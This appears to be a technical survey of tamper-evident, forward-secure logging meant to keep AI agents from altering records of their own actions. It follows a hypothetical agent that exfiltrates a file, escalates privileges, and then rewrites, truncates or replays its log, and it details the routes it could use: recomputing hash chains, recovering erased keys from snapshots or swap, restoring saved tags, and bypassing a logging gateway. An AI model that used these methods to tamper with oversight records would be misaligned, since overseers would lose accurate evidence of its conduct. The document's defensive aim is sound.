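# Protecting oversight records from AI agents that later gain write access

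## An agent that gains control over the records of its actions

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model pursues a goal by calling tools to read files, run shell commands, query databases and send email, sometimes for hours with nobody watching. The people responsible for it rely on a log, a record to which software adds an entry at each step. When a run goes wrong, or when two parties later disagree about what happened, the log is usually the main evidence. That evidence is unreliable if the agent can rewrite it. Agents run on ordinary computers, often with broad permissions, so an agent may gain control of the machine that holds its log.

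Computer security researchers dealt with this problem long before language models, when the concern was human intruders rewriting logs. Ma and Tsudik (2008), in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, observed that experienced attackers often target the logging system first. Researchers developed schemes with forward integrity, which means that an attacker who takes over a machine cannot alter entries protected earlier without the log's checker noticing. Interest in doing the same for AI agents is recent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that the cybersecurity centre of NIST, the US standards agency, has called for logging that resists tampering by the agent systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asks those who deploy agents to make their logs tamper-evident, meaning that any change will be detected, though not necessarily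 prevented.

The logging host is the machine where software creates and protects the log entries. The verifier is the person or system that later checks the log using material the agent cannot change.

### What the record contains, and who writes it

*Verifiable Agent Conversations* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which standardises the internet's protocols. It sorts record entries into six types: user messages, model replies, tool calls, tool results, reasoning and system events. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) has a longer list, which includes permission checks, access to credentials, changes to the agent's memory and messages its gateway rejected.

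Each log entry in *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) has eight fields. Five of them separately record the action the model proposed, the verdict of any automatic policy check, the human approval, the command that actually ran, and what it changed. The other three identify the sources the agent had consulted, the versions of its code, and any other agent that had delegated the task. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows why such detail matters with two invented entries from an agent that emails documents. Both include the recipient and a fingerprint of the attachment. One also includes the permission under which the agent sent the email, while the other has only a confirmation from the agent's own chat window. In Zhao's example, that difference determines whether the firm broke its policy.

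Proposals differ on whether to log the model's reasoning. The Singapore Consensus calls for logging it, including rejected plans. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out on purpose, because reasoning traces vary between models and versions, raise privacy problems, and may be covered by contracts that forbid logging them. Leaving it out is a drawback here, since a plan to tamper with the log might appear in the reasoning well before it appears in any tool call.

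In practice the writer of the log is nearly always the harness, the software that passes messages between the model and its tools. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, audited sixteen agent frameworks and found no other writer in any of them. But the harness may not be separate from the agent. Pirch and colleagues point out that in many open, extensible assistants the model, tools, memory and file access all share one trust domain, so a tool that can write files may also be able to write to the log, which would then be little different from one the agent writes itself.

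The operating system can keep its own record. Linux has long had an audit facility that logs each system call, the request a program makes when it opens a file or starts another program. *Right to History* (2026) explains that this facility records that some process wrote to a file, but cannot connect the write to a meaningful step such as "this agent edited that document under this authority". *AgentSight* (2025) tries to make that connection with small programs that run inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. They observe both the agent's decrypted traffic with its model and the system calls that follow. The software then matches the two by process ancestry, timing and arguments, and uses a language model to interpret the result. *Agent-Warden* (2026) instead follows processes and files by four fixed rules, without a language model. Both recorders work independently of the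 harness but still run on the same machine.

A larger step is to move the program that writes the log to another machine. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) puts a gateway on a host for which the agent has no credentials. The gateway approves or refuses each tool call before it takes effect, and adds its decision to a log on that host. However, an agent may have ways to act without going through the gateway. When Kodathala left the built-in shell, file and web tools of two agent systems switched on, the model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action. This bypassed the gateway, so it had nothing to log.

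Ma and Tsudik expected a small group of administrators, security staff and auditors to read the logs. Agent logs may have to convince outsiders, such as a customer, a regulator, or another company whose own agent took part in the same task. These readers did not observe the run and may not trust the operator, so it matters whether they can check a log without relying on the operator's word or using its secret keys.

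### Before and after the takeover

The threat has two phases, before and after the takeover. The takeover is the moment the agent gains full control of the logging host, including write access to the log and any keys stored there at that time. Schneier and Kelsey (1998) framed the problem this way in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, for an intruder who captures a machine at time *t*. Bindschaedler and colleagues apply the same framing to agents almost unchanged.

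Before the takeover, the agent's actions produce log entries, but the agent cannot change the log. It chooses the actions that the entries describe, and it may know exactly how the logging works. The host runs the logging software as intended. After the takeover, the agent can read, edit, delete, reorder and add entries, and it can use any key then on the host. It can also equivocate, which means giving different versions of the log to different verifiers. It cannot use a key that the host has already erased. Key evolution relies on this limit by regularly replacing and erasing keys. Entries that the host writes after the takeover have no value as evidence, because the agent decides what they contain.

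Schneier and Kelsey mentioned software agents, but as the party in need of protection. They imagined that a program sent to run on somebody else's computer might need a log that its host could not alter. With today's agents, the host needs a log that the agent cannot alter. An agent also differs from the classic intruder, who arrives at time *t* and mostly has the break-in to hide. The agent has been working on the machine since the first entry, so the entry that incriminates it may be far back in the log.

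Some systems have no first phase, because the agent can overwrite the log from the start. Pirch and colleagues found that the log is commonly an ordinary file that the agent's tools can already overwrite.

A host should send every log entry to another machine as soon as it exists, if it can. Schneier and Kelsey write that with a reliable, fast and permanent connection to a trusted machine, the problem does not come up, and their scheme is for hosts without one. Many agents do have a good connection, so the case for forward integrity is narrower than it was for a smart card in 1998. But Ma and Tsudik note that when the remote server is unavailable, the host stores entries locally until the server returns, and an agent could take control in that interval. The entries already written but not yet protected at the time of the takeover form the exposure window, and much of the engineering consists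 of making that window small.

A running example makes it possible to compare mechanisms. An agent produces one log entry per second. Entry 300, five minutes into the run, records a forbidden action: the agent has emailed a confidential file to an outside address. It carries on with its task and eventually finds a way to raise its own rights on the machine. The takeover comes just after entry 1,230, fifteen and a half minutes after the email. (Real agents work in bursts, but one entry per second is also the rate that Bindschaedler and colleagues assume in their cost estimates.)

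The agent can now replace entry 300 with something harmless, or delete it and close the gap. It can also cut the log off after entry 299 (truncation), which removes 931 entries but leaves a remainder that looks complete. Or it can leave entry 300 alone and remove only the last few entries before 1,230, which probably record how it obtained its new rights. Ma and Tsudik think an intruder would naturally choose the last option.

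### Four levels of access

"Control" covers quite different situations, and a defence that holds in one may be useless in the next.

| The agent has | What it can do to the record | What may still be out of its reach |
|---|---|---|
| Write access to the log file | Edit, delete, reorder or add entries in the file | Keys in the memory or files of other accounts |
| Administrator rights | Lift file protections, replace the logging software, read keys from disk or from running programs | Other machines; parts of the kernel, if the system restricts its own administrators |
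| Kernel control | Read all ordinary memory and falsify what kernel-level recorders observe | Other machines; separate hardware with its own protected storage |
| Control of the outside store | Replace the copies and hashes that a verifier would use for comparison | Whatever an independent third party holds |

Ordinary operating-system protections work against the lowest of these levels. Pirch and colleagues list strict file permissions and Linux's append-only attribute, which lets a program add lines to a file but not change existing ones. An administrator can turn the attribute off. Recorders like AgentSight remain reliable if the harness is compromised, but not if the kernel is, because the kernel supplies everything they observe.

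A full takeover therefore requires at least administrator rights, and kernel control if the logging software keeps its keys in the kernel. An agent could control the outside store without being an administrator anywhere, for instance if somebody left the password for the company's log archive in a file the agent can read. Kodathala states that a fully compromised gateway host defeats the aiAuthZ design.

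### Hashes, authentication codes and signatures

Nearly all the defences use three tools from cryptography.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces a 32-byte hash. The same input always gives the same hash, and a small change to the input gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash or to recover an input from its hash. Computing a hash requires no secret key, so anyone who has the data can do it.

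A message authentication code uses a secret key and the data to compute a tag, a short value that shows the data have not changed since someone with the key computed the tag. HMAC, a widely used construction, builds the tag from a hash function. The verifier needs the same key to check the tag, so anyone who can check tags can also forge them.

A digital signature avoids this by using a pair of keys. The private key makes signatures and the public key checks them, so the verifier holds nothing a forger could use. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026), which describes a tool that screens AI-made plans for editing genomes, recommends that real deployments assign verification to a party that cannot sign.

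Whoever holds the key to a tag or signature scheme can authenticate any text, including a false account of past events, so much depends on where the key is when the agent takes control. The released version of BioFirewall approves plans with an HMAC key held in the same process as the screening software. Ali and colleagues rightly conclude that such a tag shows only that nobody without access to the process has altered the approval.

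### Why a hash chain is not enough

Many proposals for agent logs start from a hash chain, a sequence in which each entry contains the hash of the one before it. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, another individual draft submitted to the IETF, defines the link like this:

prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N−1))))

JCS writes out a record in a fixed way, so the same record always produces the same bytes. The resulting hash is 64 hex characters long. If somebody changes only record 300, its hash no longer matches the value stored in record 301, and the verifier detects a break.

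But every part of the formula is public. In the running example, the agent replaces record 300 with a harmless one, computes its hash and puts the result into record 301. That changes record 301, so the agent computes a new hash for it and puts that into record 302, and so on up to record 1,230. It has to replace 930 hashes in all. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured about 48 microseconds to prepare and chain one entry on a laptop-class machine. At that rate, the agent finishes in less than a twentieth of a second. The altered records pass Sharif's verification procedure because the first record has no predecessor, each stored hash matches, the timestamps never run backwards and each record names the one before it. Sharif also allows for signatures, but the signing key is the agent's own. If that key is on the host, the agent can sign all 931 altered records again.

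Ali and colleagues say that someone with administrative control can rewrite their chain from any point and recompute the rest. The chain therefore detects accidents and unprivileged tampering but "not a privileged rewrite".

This affects how to read test results for such logs. Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a 10,000-entry log at ten positions, and a bare hash chain caught every edit except the one to the final entry. It caught the other nine because the simulated attacker did not recompute the later hashes. An attacker who did would have escaped detection every time.

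The chain is still useful because it ties all the entries together. If a single hash from late in the chain is stored off the host before the takeover, the agent cannot alter anything before that hash without causing a mismatch. A hash stored this way is called a checkpoint. Ali and colleagues also offer a keyed version of the chain, which stops an agent that can write to the log but does not have the key. An agent that takes over the host gets the key too, unless the host has destroyed the one it used for the earlier entries.

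### Four questions about a log

People often call a log "tamper-proof" or "verified" without saying what they checked. It helps to separate four questions, because evidence that answers one may be irrelevant to the others.

Was an entry changed? Tags, signatures and checkpoints address this directly, and it is where forward integrity gives its strongest guarantee.

An entry may be missing because the agent removed it or because it never reached the log. If the agent removed it, a chain backed by a secret or a checkpoint can reveal a gap in the middle, but a missing ending is harder to detect because every opening stretch of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. Cryptography can't protect an entry that never reached the log, so completeness, meaning that every relevant action was logged, has to be established from outside the log. In one of Zhao's constructed cases, the agent's signed and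 chained log passes verification with three emails in it, while the mail gateway has four.

A hash chain cannot show whether an entry was true when the software wrote it. Dai and colleagues gave a harness a hash chain and then made it write false records, leaving out a reply by the model in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in 14 others. The chain verified in all 28 runs. Kelsey had conceded this limit years earlier, in a message that Travis H. (2006) passed on to a mailing list in *Interesting bit of a quote*, saying that such logs are useful only if the machine is trustworthy when it writes each entry. The two-phase model assumes that the machine is trustworthy until the takeover.

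Recovering an overwritten entry requires another copy of it. Schneier and Kelsey state that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion, and that preventing it requires a medium that cannot be overwritten, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. Such a store is tamper-preventing, meaning that it does not carry out changes to existing entries. Some log formats make recovery harder still. To protect privacy, Sharif's records store a hash of what the agent sent to a tool instead of the content. Suppose the agent in the example overwrites entry 300 and the verifier finds that its tag no longer matches. The verifier then has proof that somebody rewrote the entry, but without another copy it cannot learn from the log that the entry concerned an email, or which file was sent and to whom.

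## Proofs about keys that change and are erased

A tag on every link of a hash chain can stop an agent from rebuilding the chain after a takeover, but only if the host has already destroyed the keys used to make the older tags.

Schneier and Kelsey published a design of this kind in January 1998. The host makes each new key from the previous one with a one-way function, then erases the previous one, a process called key evolution. Bellare and Yee supplied definitions and proofs in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (2001), whose first version also dates from 1998. In the message that Travis H. passed on, Kelsey wrote that at least two other people had apparently developed the idea independently.

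### The Schneier–Kelsey construction

Before the first entry, the logging host and the verifier share a random secret, A(0). To write entry number j, the host starts with its current authentication key A(j), the content D(j), and a label W(j) for the type of entry. Schneier and Kelsey then have it do the following:

1. Derive an encryption key: K(j) = hash("Encryption Key", W(j), A(j))
2. Encrypt the content: C(j) = Encrypt(K(j), D(j))
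3. Extend the hash chain: Y(j) = hash(Y(j−1), C(j), W(j))
4. Tag the new link: Z(j) = MAC(A(j), Y(j))
5. Write the entry: L(j) = W(j), C(j), Y(j), Z(j)
6. Derive the next key, A(j+1) = hash("Increment Hash", A(j)), and erase A(j) and K(j)

Steps 1 and 2 keep old entries secret from an intruder, but forward integrity doesn't depend on them. They also let the verifier give a third person K(j) to read one entry without enabling that person to forge one, because A(j) can't be worked out from K(j). Since K(j) is computed partly from W(j), someone who lies about an entry's type to get access receives a key that won't decrypt it.

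Steps 3, 4 and 6 provide the integrity. The tag covers Y(j), and Y(j) depends on every earlier entry, so one valid tag authenticates the whole log up to that point. To check the log, the verifier starts from A(0), repeats the key update until it reaches the key for the last entry, recomputes the hash chain and compares the last tag.

Suppose the host in the running example works this way. When the agent takes over just after entry 1,230, it finds 1,230 entries and the key A(1231). It replaces entry 300 with something harmless and recomputes Y(300) to Y(1230), which takes no secret. All 931 tags from Z(300) onwards are then wrong. To correct Z(300), the agent needs A(300), which it could get only by running the hash function backwards 931 times. Even correcting the last tag, Z(1230), would require running it backwards once to get A(1230). The agent can compute future keys, but it cannot recover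 any past key. The verifier can compute the past keys because it still has A(0).

Schneier and Kelsey note that an attacker who gains control before the key update learns A(t), so the entry just written is not protected. Loggers that queue entries before tagging them leave them exposed for longer.

Using a different key each time is not enough. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive separate encryption keys for each batch of entries from one master secret, so that an operator can give an auditor the keys to a few entries and no others. This suits their purpose, but anyone who obtains the master secret can derive the keys for past and future batches. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the host has no such secret once it has erased A(0).

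To check entry j, however, the verifier must derive every key up to j in order, which Yağız, Horasan and Yurttakal (2026) count as a practical limitation in *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments*. With fast cryptography, this takes little time. QuickLog, a logger that Hoang, Wu and Yuan built in *Faster Yet Safer*, verifies a 256-byte entry in 73 nanoseconds. They cite a web server that produced 2.76 million log events a day. At that speed, a verifier could check a day's log in about a fifth of a second.

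### Bellare and Yee's definition of forward integrity

Schneier and Kelsey argued informally that an attacker cannot compute earlier keys. Bellare and Yee defined exactly what the attacker may do and what counts as success, so they could prove a limit on the attacker's chance of success.

They start with a stateful generator. It holds a short secret state, and at each step it produces an output block and a new state:

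(Out(i), St(i)) = Next(St(i−1))

A generator is pseudorandom if no efficient attacker can tell its output from random strings. The usual definition assumes the attacker never sees the generator's state, but Bellare and Yee's experiment lets the attacker break in and read it.

In the experiment, the adversary receives either the generator's real output blocks or random strings of the same length, one at a time. After each block, the adversary decides whether to ask for another or break in. If it breaks in after block i, it receives the real state St(i) and must guess which kind of blocks it saw. Its advantage is the probability that it answers "real" when the blocks are real, minus the probability that it answers "real" when they are random. The generator is forward-secure if every efficient adversary has a negligible advantage.

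An authentication scheme follows almost directly from the generator. The scheme splits time into n periods, and in period i the host uses Out(i) as the key of an ordinary message authentication code. At the end of each period, the host runs the generator and erases the old key and state.

The formal definition of forward integrity uses a second experiment:

- In each period, the adversary may choose messages and receive their tags.
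- It decides when to move to the next period and when to break in.
- If it breaks in during period i, it receives the current key Out(i) and state St(i).
- It wins if it then produces a message with a valid tag for an earlier period j, and it never received a tag for that message in period j.

A scheme has forward integrity if every efficient adversary has a negligible chance of winning.

These rules give the adversary a lot of power, and modelling an AI agent requires most of it. The agent's tool calls largely determine what the log contains, so it can choose messages, and it may be able to choose when to attempt a takeover. If it can read the log while it works, it can also adapt its next action to the tags so far. Not every later definition allows this adaptation. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) uses an experiment in which the adversary must choose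 all its messages before it sees any tags, whereas Hoang and colleagues let it adapt its messages to the tags it has seen.

### What the theorem bounds

Bellare and Yee's theorem limits the adversary's chance of winning. In its basic form the bound is:

chance of forgery ≤ (advantage against the generator) + n × (chance of forging the ordinary authentication code)

The theorem shows that anyone who can forge old entries with a noticeable chance of success can also break either the generator or the authentication code. Cryptographers have good reason to think both are hard to break, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

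The proof has two steps. The first replaces all the keys from the generator with truly random ones. If the adversary succeeded noticeably less often after this change, its success rate could be used to tell the generator's output from random strings. A forward-secure generator rules that out, so the replacement can lower the adversary's success rate by at most the first term.

In the second step, the keys are random and independent, so the state the adversary stole is unrelated to any earlier key. To forge an entry from period j, the adversary must forge an ordinary authentication code under a key it has never seen. Anyone using this adversary to attack a single authentication code must guess in advance which period it will pick. With n periods, the guess is right at least one time in n, which gives the factor n in the second term.

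The generator can be built from an ordinary one that stretches a short random string into a longer one. Half of the longer string is the output, and the other half is the next state. A similar argument replaces the steps with random values one by one, then puts the real states back. An attacker's advantage against the generator is therefore at most 2n times the advantage against the ordinary one.

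Hoang and colleagues worked out the simpler case of a new key for every entry, and call the property forward authenticity. QuickLog uses a keyed function F, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key, and an authentication code G:

S(i) = F(S(i−1), 0)  
K(i) = F(S(i−1), 1)  
T(i) = G(K(i), M(i))

Here S(i) is the state, K(i) the key and T(i) the tag on message M(i). They build both functions from the AES cipher and arrive at a concrete bound:

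chance of forgery ≤ (6pq + 4q² + 6sq) / 2¹²⁸ + 1 / 2^τ

The log has q entries, the attacker evaluates the cipher p times, s is a limit on message length in blocks, and each tag is τ bits long. In the running example, q is 1,230. Say the tags are 64 bits long and the agent evaluates the cipher 2⁸⁰ times. Its chance of forging an entry is then at most about one in 38 billion. (The proof treats AES with a fixed key as an ideal random permutation, which is a common simplification but still an assumption.)

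Bellare and Yee's approach would have made the last term q / 2^τ. Hoang and colleagues avoided the extra factor by analysing many keys together instead of guessing which one the adversary would attack. This lets them use 8-byte tags without the guarantee weakening as the log grows.

### Why the key and the state must be separate

In these proofs, one secret makes the tag and another makes the next key. KennyLoggings, a Linux logger that Paccagnella and colleagues presented in 2020, uses the same value for both. It tags an entry with K(i), then hashes K(i) to get the next key.

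Using K(i) both to make tags and to derive later keys breaks the proof. After a takeover, the agent may have both a tag made with K(i) and a later key derived from it. The usual guarantee for an authentication code covers an attacker who sees tags, and the guarantee for a generator covers one who sees its output. Neither covers an attacker who sees both for the same secret. Hoang and colleagues conclude that Bellare and Yee's proof does not apply to KennyLoggings, contrary to its designers' claim. They add that a different, harder proof would work if one models the hash function as an ideal random function.

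In Schneier and Kelsey's 1998 design, A(j) likewise both tags link j and produces A(j+1), so the design also needs the stronger assumption about its hash function. The standard theorem doesn't cover this double use, but that alone doesn't give an attacker a way to forge entries. A new design has little reason to accept this gap. QuickLog uses separate values for the two roles, and they take up 32 bytes in total.

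Zhao and colleagues use the same separation in XLog, the cryptographic part of a newer Linux logger called Nitro, and add a third output that hides stored tags. Nitro runs a separate chain of keys on each processor core so that the cores don't have to wait for each other. With N cores, the bound on the attacker's advantage is N times larger. Their test machine had 36 cores, so the proof guarantees about five fewer bits of security.

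### Order and gaps

The definition of forward integrity covers forged tags, but the agent might also reorder or delete entries whose tags are genuine. Bellare and Yee therefore number the entries and compute each tag over both the entry and its number. If entries 250 and 251 share a key and the agent swaps them, both tags are still valid, but the numbers are out of order. If the agent deletes entry 250, the numbers jump from 249 to 251, and it can't renumber the later entries without their keys.

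Entry numbers should continue from one key period to the next. With a new key every 60 entries, entry 300 is the last entry of period 5. If the numbers went back to 1 at the start of each period, the agent could delete that entry without leaving a gap, because period 5 would run from 1 to 59 and period 6 would start at 1 as usual. Continuous numbering reveals the deletion because entry 301 would follow entry 299. A host can also end each period with an entry recording how many entries it wrote in that period. Without this count, a period with no entries looks the same as one whose entries were all deleted. Neither measure detects truncation at the end of the log, where no later number remains to show a gap.

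Using a new key for every entry fixes the order without sequence numbers, because a tag made with the key for position 300 is valid only at that position. Hoang and colleagues rely on this in QuickLog2, which saves space by combining all the tags into one with XOR, a bitwise operation whose result doesn't depend on order. If several entries shared a key, the agent could swap them without changing the combined tag.

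### Key periods in the running example

With a new key every 60 entries, the takeover after entry 1,230 comes halfway through period 21. The host has erased the keys for the first 20 periods, so entries 1 to 1,200 are protected, including entry 300. But the agent now holds the key for period 21, so it can change, remove or reorder entries 1,201 to 1,230 and give them correct numbers and tags.

Those 30 entries cover the last half minute before the takeover, when the agent was probably escalating its privileges. The log would still show the verifier that the agent emailed the confidential file, but its account of how the agent then gained control of the machine might be false. That part of the record could matter more to an operator trying to fix the vulnerability.

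With a new key for every entry, the agent finds only A(1231) and cannot alter any entry already in the log. Paccagnella and colleagues recommended this because an attacker who starts and finishes within one key period has the key to all the entries that record the attack.

Changing keys at short intervals comes close to the same result. Bellare and Yee stated that even an unoptimised implementation could update keys every 100 milliseconds without noticeable load. At one entry per second, each entry would have its own key. But in a burst of activity, an exploit that finished within a tenth of a second could leave several entries under the same key.

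Changing keys at fixed time intervals also limits how long a key is kept when no new entries arrive. Suppose the agent writes nothing for an hour after entry 1,230 and then takes over. A host that changes keys every 60 entries would still have the key for entries 1,201 to 1,230, while a host that changes keys every minute would have erased it long before. Even a host that uses a new key for each entry should change the key immediately after writing, rather than when the next entry arrives.

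A key that never changes gives the agent all 1,230 entries. Current ways of rating agent logs can miss the difference between permanent and evolving keys. *Auditable Agents* (2026) grades the integrity of records on four levels, from no protection through append-only and hash-chained to digitally signed, but has no level for evolving keys. A log signed with a permanent key on the host would get the top grade, even though an agent that took over the host could re-sign everything. Schneier and Kelsey's log would survive the takeover but miss the top grade because its entries are not signed. For now the distinction affects few products, because only two of the approaches that *Auditable Agents* surveyed had any cryptographic or tamper-evident protection.

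### Getting the first secret to the verifier

The log's protection depends on keeping A(0) secret. An agent that learns A(0) can compute A(300) with 300 hashes and forge the corresponding entry, and it can forge every other entry the same way.

In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, either the verifier creates the secret A(0) and gives it to the host, or the host creates it and sends it securely to the verifier. In the second case, the host signs a message containing A(0), encrypts it so that only the verifier can read it, and puts the encrypted message in the first log entry. The host never stores A(0) there unencrypted, because an attacker who later took over the host could use it to start a replacement log. The verifier sends back a signed reply that includes a hash of what it received. If no valid reply arrives before a deadline, the host writes an entry saying that startup failed and closes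 the log. Without this step, an attacker could delete the log and claim that it had never properly started.

Most operators of AI agents could take the simpler approach of having the verifier create the secret and install it before the agent's first action. The main risk is then a configuration mistake. If the launch script leaves A(0) in a settings file or environment variable that the agent can read, all later updating and erasing is useless.

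The verifier must also protect A(0) as long as anyone may need to check the log, since whoever holds it can forge entries. Schneier and Kelsey suggest splitting it among n machines so that any m of them together can recover it. They also describe a version in which the host announces in advance that its log will end at entry N. The verifier computes A(N) and all the decryption keys, then deletes A(0). An attacker who later broke into the verifier could read the log and write its final entry, but couldn't alter the others. This version would suit an agent with a fixed budget of steps better than one that runs until it finishes.

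### Whether erasure is real

The proofs assume that erased keys cannot be recovered. Schneier and Kelsey assume that the host can irretrievably delete information in short-term memory. Hoang and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot recover deleted states, and Zhao and colleagues assume the same of overwritten variables. These assumptions concern hardware and software, so no theorem about the cryptography can establish them.

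Compilers speed up programs by removing writes whose results the program never reads, so they may remove the instruction that erases an old key by overwriting it with zeros. Hoang and colleagues warn that KennyLoggings has to guard against this. QuickLog avoids the problem by overwriting each old key and state with the new ones. The compiler has to keep these writes because the program will use the new values later.

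Other copies of the key are harder to control. An operating system may move part of its memory to a swap file on disk when memory runs short. A laptop that hibernates saves its memory to disk, and a snapshot of a running virtual machine can contain the whole memory, including the current key. Backups may then preserve any of these files for months. The logging program can erase its own copy completely without detecting or erasing the others.

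The agent can derive every later key from a single old one. If an operator took a snapshot after entry 180 and the agent finds it after the takeover, the agent has A(181). It can compute A(300) in 119 steps and rewrite everything from entry 181 onwards. If the operator took the snapshot after entry 400, it contains A(401), and entry 300 is still safe. How much of the log is protected therefore depends on the age of the oldest surviving key, whatever the nominal key period.

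Restoring a snapshot causes a further problem because the host returns to an old key and reuses it for new entries. Two different entries can then have valid tags for the same position. QuickLog's authentication code is secure for only one message per key. Hoang and colleagues show that three suitably chosen messages under the same key let an attacker compute a valid tag for a fourth by combining the three tags with XOR. Operators often roll agents' machines back after a failed run, and the host needs a new secret each time.

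The logging program can lock its keys into memory so that the system does not swap them to disk. Operators can exclude that memory from snapshots, or they can stop logging and install a new secret around each snapshot. An agent with administrator rights may search the disk thoroughly, so a single forgotten copy of a key is a greater risk than it would be with a hurried intruder.

The proofs also assume that the agent learns nothing about the keys before the takeover. The more secret material a system holds, the riskier this assumption is. For speed, KennyLoggings computes 200,000 keys in advance and holds them in 3.2 megabytes of kernel memory. These keys are for future entries, so a takeover would not expose the keys to past entries. But an agent that read some of them early, through a side channel such as the timing of memory accesses, could save them and forge the corresponding entries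 once it had write access. A system with 32 bytes of secrets has much less to leak, and each leaked value is soon out of date.

### Why a fresh secret is needed after a takeover

Key evolution protects only past entries. The agent can compute A(1232) and every later key from A(1231) because the update function is public. Schneier and Kelsey expect an attacker to save the keys as soon as it gains control.

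This remains true after the agent loses control. Suppose the operator notices the takeover, removes the agent's administrator rights, repairs the software, and lets the host continue its old chain of keys. Entries written from then on may be accurate, but if the agent saved A(1231), it can derive the keys for all of them. It could then forge an entry with only write access to the log file, without taking over the machine again.

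To restore protection, the host needs a new random secret that does not depend on anything the agent could have seen. Hashing the old key with the time or the machine's name does not help, because the agent can do the same calculation. The operator should also install the secret only after removing the agent from the machine. Otherwise the agent reads the new secret too, and the verifier keeps accepting whatever the agent writes.

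In Schneier and Kelsey's startup exchange, the host proves its identity with a private signing key, which the agent may have copied during the takeover. If so, the agent could start a new log in the host's name with a secret of its own choosing. The operator must therefore revoke the old certificate and issue a new signing key before the host sends a new A(0). Schneier and Kelsey list revoking certificates, wiping the machine's storage and restoring it from a clean backup among the measures victims can take after an attack. That backup must not contain the new secret, or an old one that the host would start using again.

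An operator may not know that a takeover happened, or when. Schneier and Kelsey point out that an attacker can leave the old entries alone and continue the log, and might even invent a break-in hours after the real one. Installing fresh secrets on a schedule, for instance whenever a clean machine starts a new task, gives some protection against unnoticed takeovers. If the agent has lost control before the next change of secret, the keys it saved stop working at that change. The verifier must receive each new secret over a channel the agent does not control, and record which entries belong to which secret.

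## Proofs and attacks concerning deleted endings and outside verifiers

Forward integrity stops an agent from rewriting old entries, so the agent may try to remove them instead. Suppose the agent in the running example takes over after entry 1,230 and deletes everything from entry 300 onwards. The remaining log is identical to the one the host had one second before the email. Under Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the verifier derives the keys up to A(299), recomputes the hash chain and finds every tag correct, because the host made them all.

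### When a shortened log passes as complete

After this truncation, the agent can never extend the log, because the next valid entry would be number 300, tagged with A(300), and the agent has only A(1231) and later keys. The deletion therefore goes unnoticed only if the verifier has no reason to expect a 300th entry. Ma and Tsudik point out that a verifier usually has no such reason, because most systems log events as they happen, at uneven intervals. If the host wrote entries at a fixed rate, the verifier could work out how many there should be, but they object that fixed-rate logging would waste the machine's capacity.

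End-of-period marks can reveal a deleted ending if the periods follow the clock. Suppose the host changes its key every minute and writes a mark at the end of each minute. A verifier who collects the log just after the takeover, twenty and a half minutes into the run, expects twenty marks but finds only four in the shortened log. The agent can't forge the missing sixteen because the host has erased the keys for those minutes.

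If the host instead changes its key after every 60 entries, the same cut can go undetected. The remaining log has four full periods and a fifth with 59 entries, so it looks like an intact log that is one entry short of its next key change.

Hartung's *Advanced Cryptographic Techniques for Protecting Log Data* describes a defence that works without a clock. The host adds a mark to the log at the end of each key period. When someone checks the log, the host must also prove that it holds the key for the period implied by the number of marks. The verifier can, for example, send a random number for the host to sign with its current key. If an agent holding the key for period 21 cuts the log back to four marks, it needs the key for period 5, which it can't derive from the later key.

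Hartung used this technique in two logging schemes and proved both secure against truncation, apparently the first valid proofs of this kind. But an agent that takes over during period 21 can still cut the log back to the end of period 20, which removes entries 1,201 to 1,230. Using a new key for every entry prevents this but may slow the host down. Hartung says that protecting the newest entries between key changes without outside help is an open problem.

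### Folding every tag into one

Ma and Tsudik's own solution is to leave the agent without any tag that fits a shorter log. The host keeps one running tag, µ, for the whole log. For each new entry L(i), it makes an ordinary tag with the current key and hashes it together with the previous running tag:

µ(1) = MAC(A(1), L(1))  
µ(i) = hash(µ(i−1), MAC(A(i), L(i)))

The host then erases the old running tag, the entry's own tag and the key A(i). With three entries, the calculation looks like this:

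µ(1) = MAC(A(1), "opened file")  
µ(2) = hash(µ(1), MAC(A(2), "emailed file"))  
µ(3) = hash(µ(2), MAC(A(3), "closed file"))

The host now has µ(3), the key A(4) and the three entries. An agent that wants the log to end after "opened file" needs µ(1). It would have to reverse the hash function twice to get µ(1) from µ(3), and it can't recompute µ(1) without A(1). The verifier has A(1), so it can repeat the whole calculation and compare the result with µ(3).

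The agent could also throw the log away and start another. To prevent this, the host registers its first keys with a trusted server before it can come under attack, so the server knows that a log exists. When a log is finished, the host writes a closing entry and erases its remaining keys, so an agent that takes over later has no key to use.

Running tags are in practical use. Axoflow's *The secure-logging manual page* describes a logger that applies an authentication code repeatedly over the whole archive and stores the result in a separate file.

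The drawback of a running tag is that if the agent changes one character in entry 12, the tag no longer matches and the verifier can't tell which of the 1,230 entries is wrong. An agent that can't hide the email could still cast doubt on the entry that records it by damaging the log. Keeping each entry's own tag as well would let the verifier locate the damage, but the agent could then combine the first 299 tags into a valid running tag for the shorter log. Ma and Tsudik's extended version keeps both kinds of tag, but Hartung notes that it protects only the entries before its most recent "anchor point". Hartung's alternative builds some redundancy into the combined signature, so a verifier can still identify and check the unaltered entries if the number of altered ones stays below a set limit.

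A running tag also fails if the agent saved an earlier one. Ma and Tsudik treat the tag as part of the log file, which a verifier may request at any time. An intruder who arrives at entry 1,230 sees only µ(1230). But an agent that could read the file all along might copy µ(299) just before sending the email, then restore it with the first 299 entries after the takeover. Hartung observes that no scheme can reject such a restored log unless the verifier has other trusted information, such as the current time or the number of entries so far. A verifier could also expose the restored log by asking for proof of possession of the current key. For AI agents, the host should therefore keep the running tag, like the keys, where the agent can't read it.

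### Missing entries blamed on a crash

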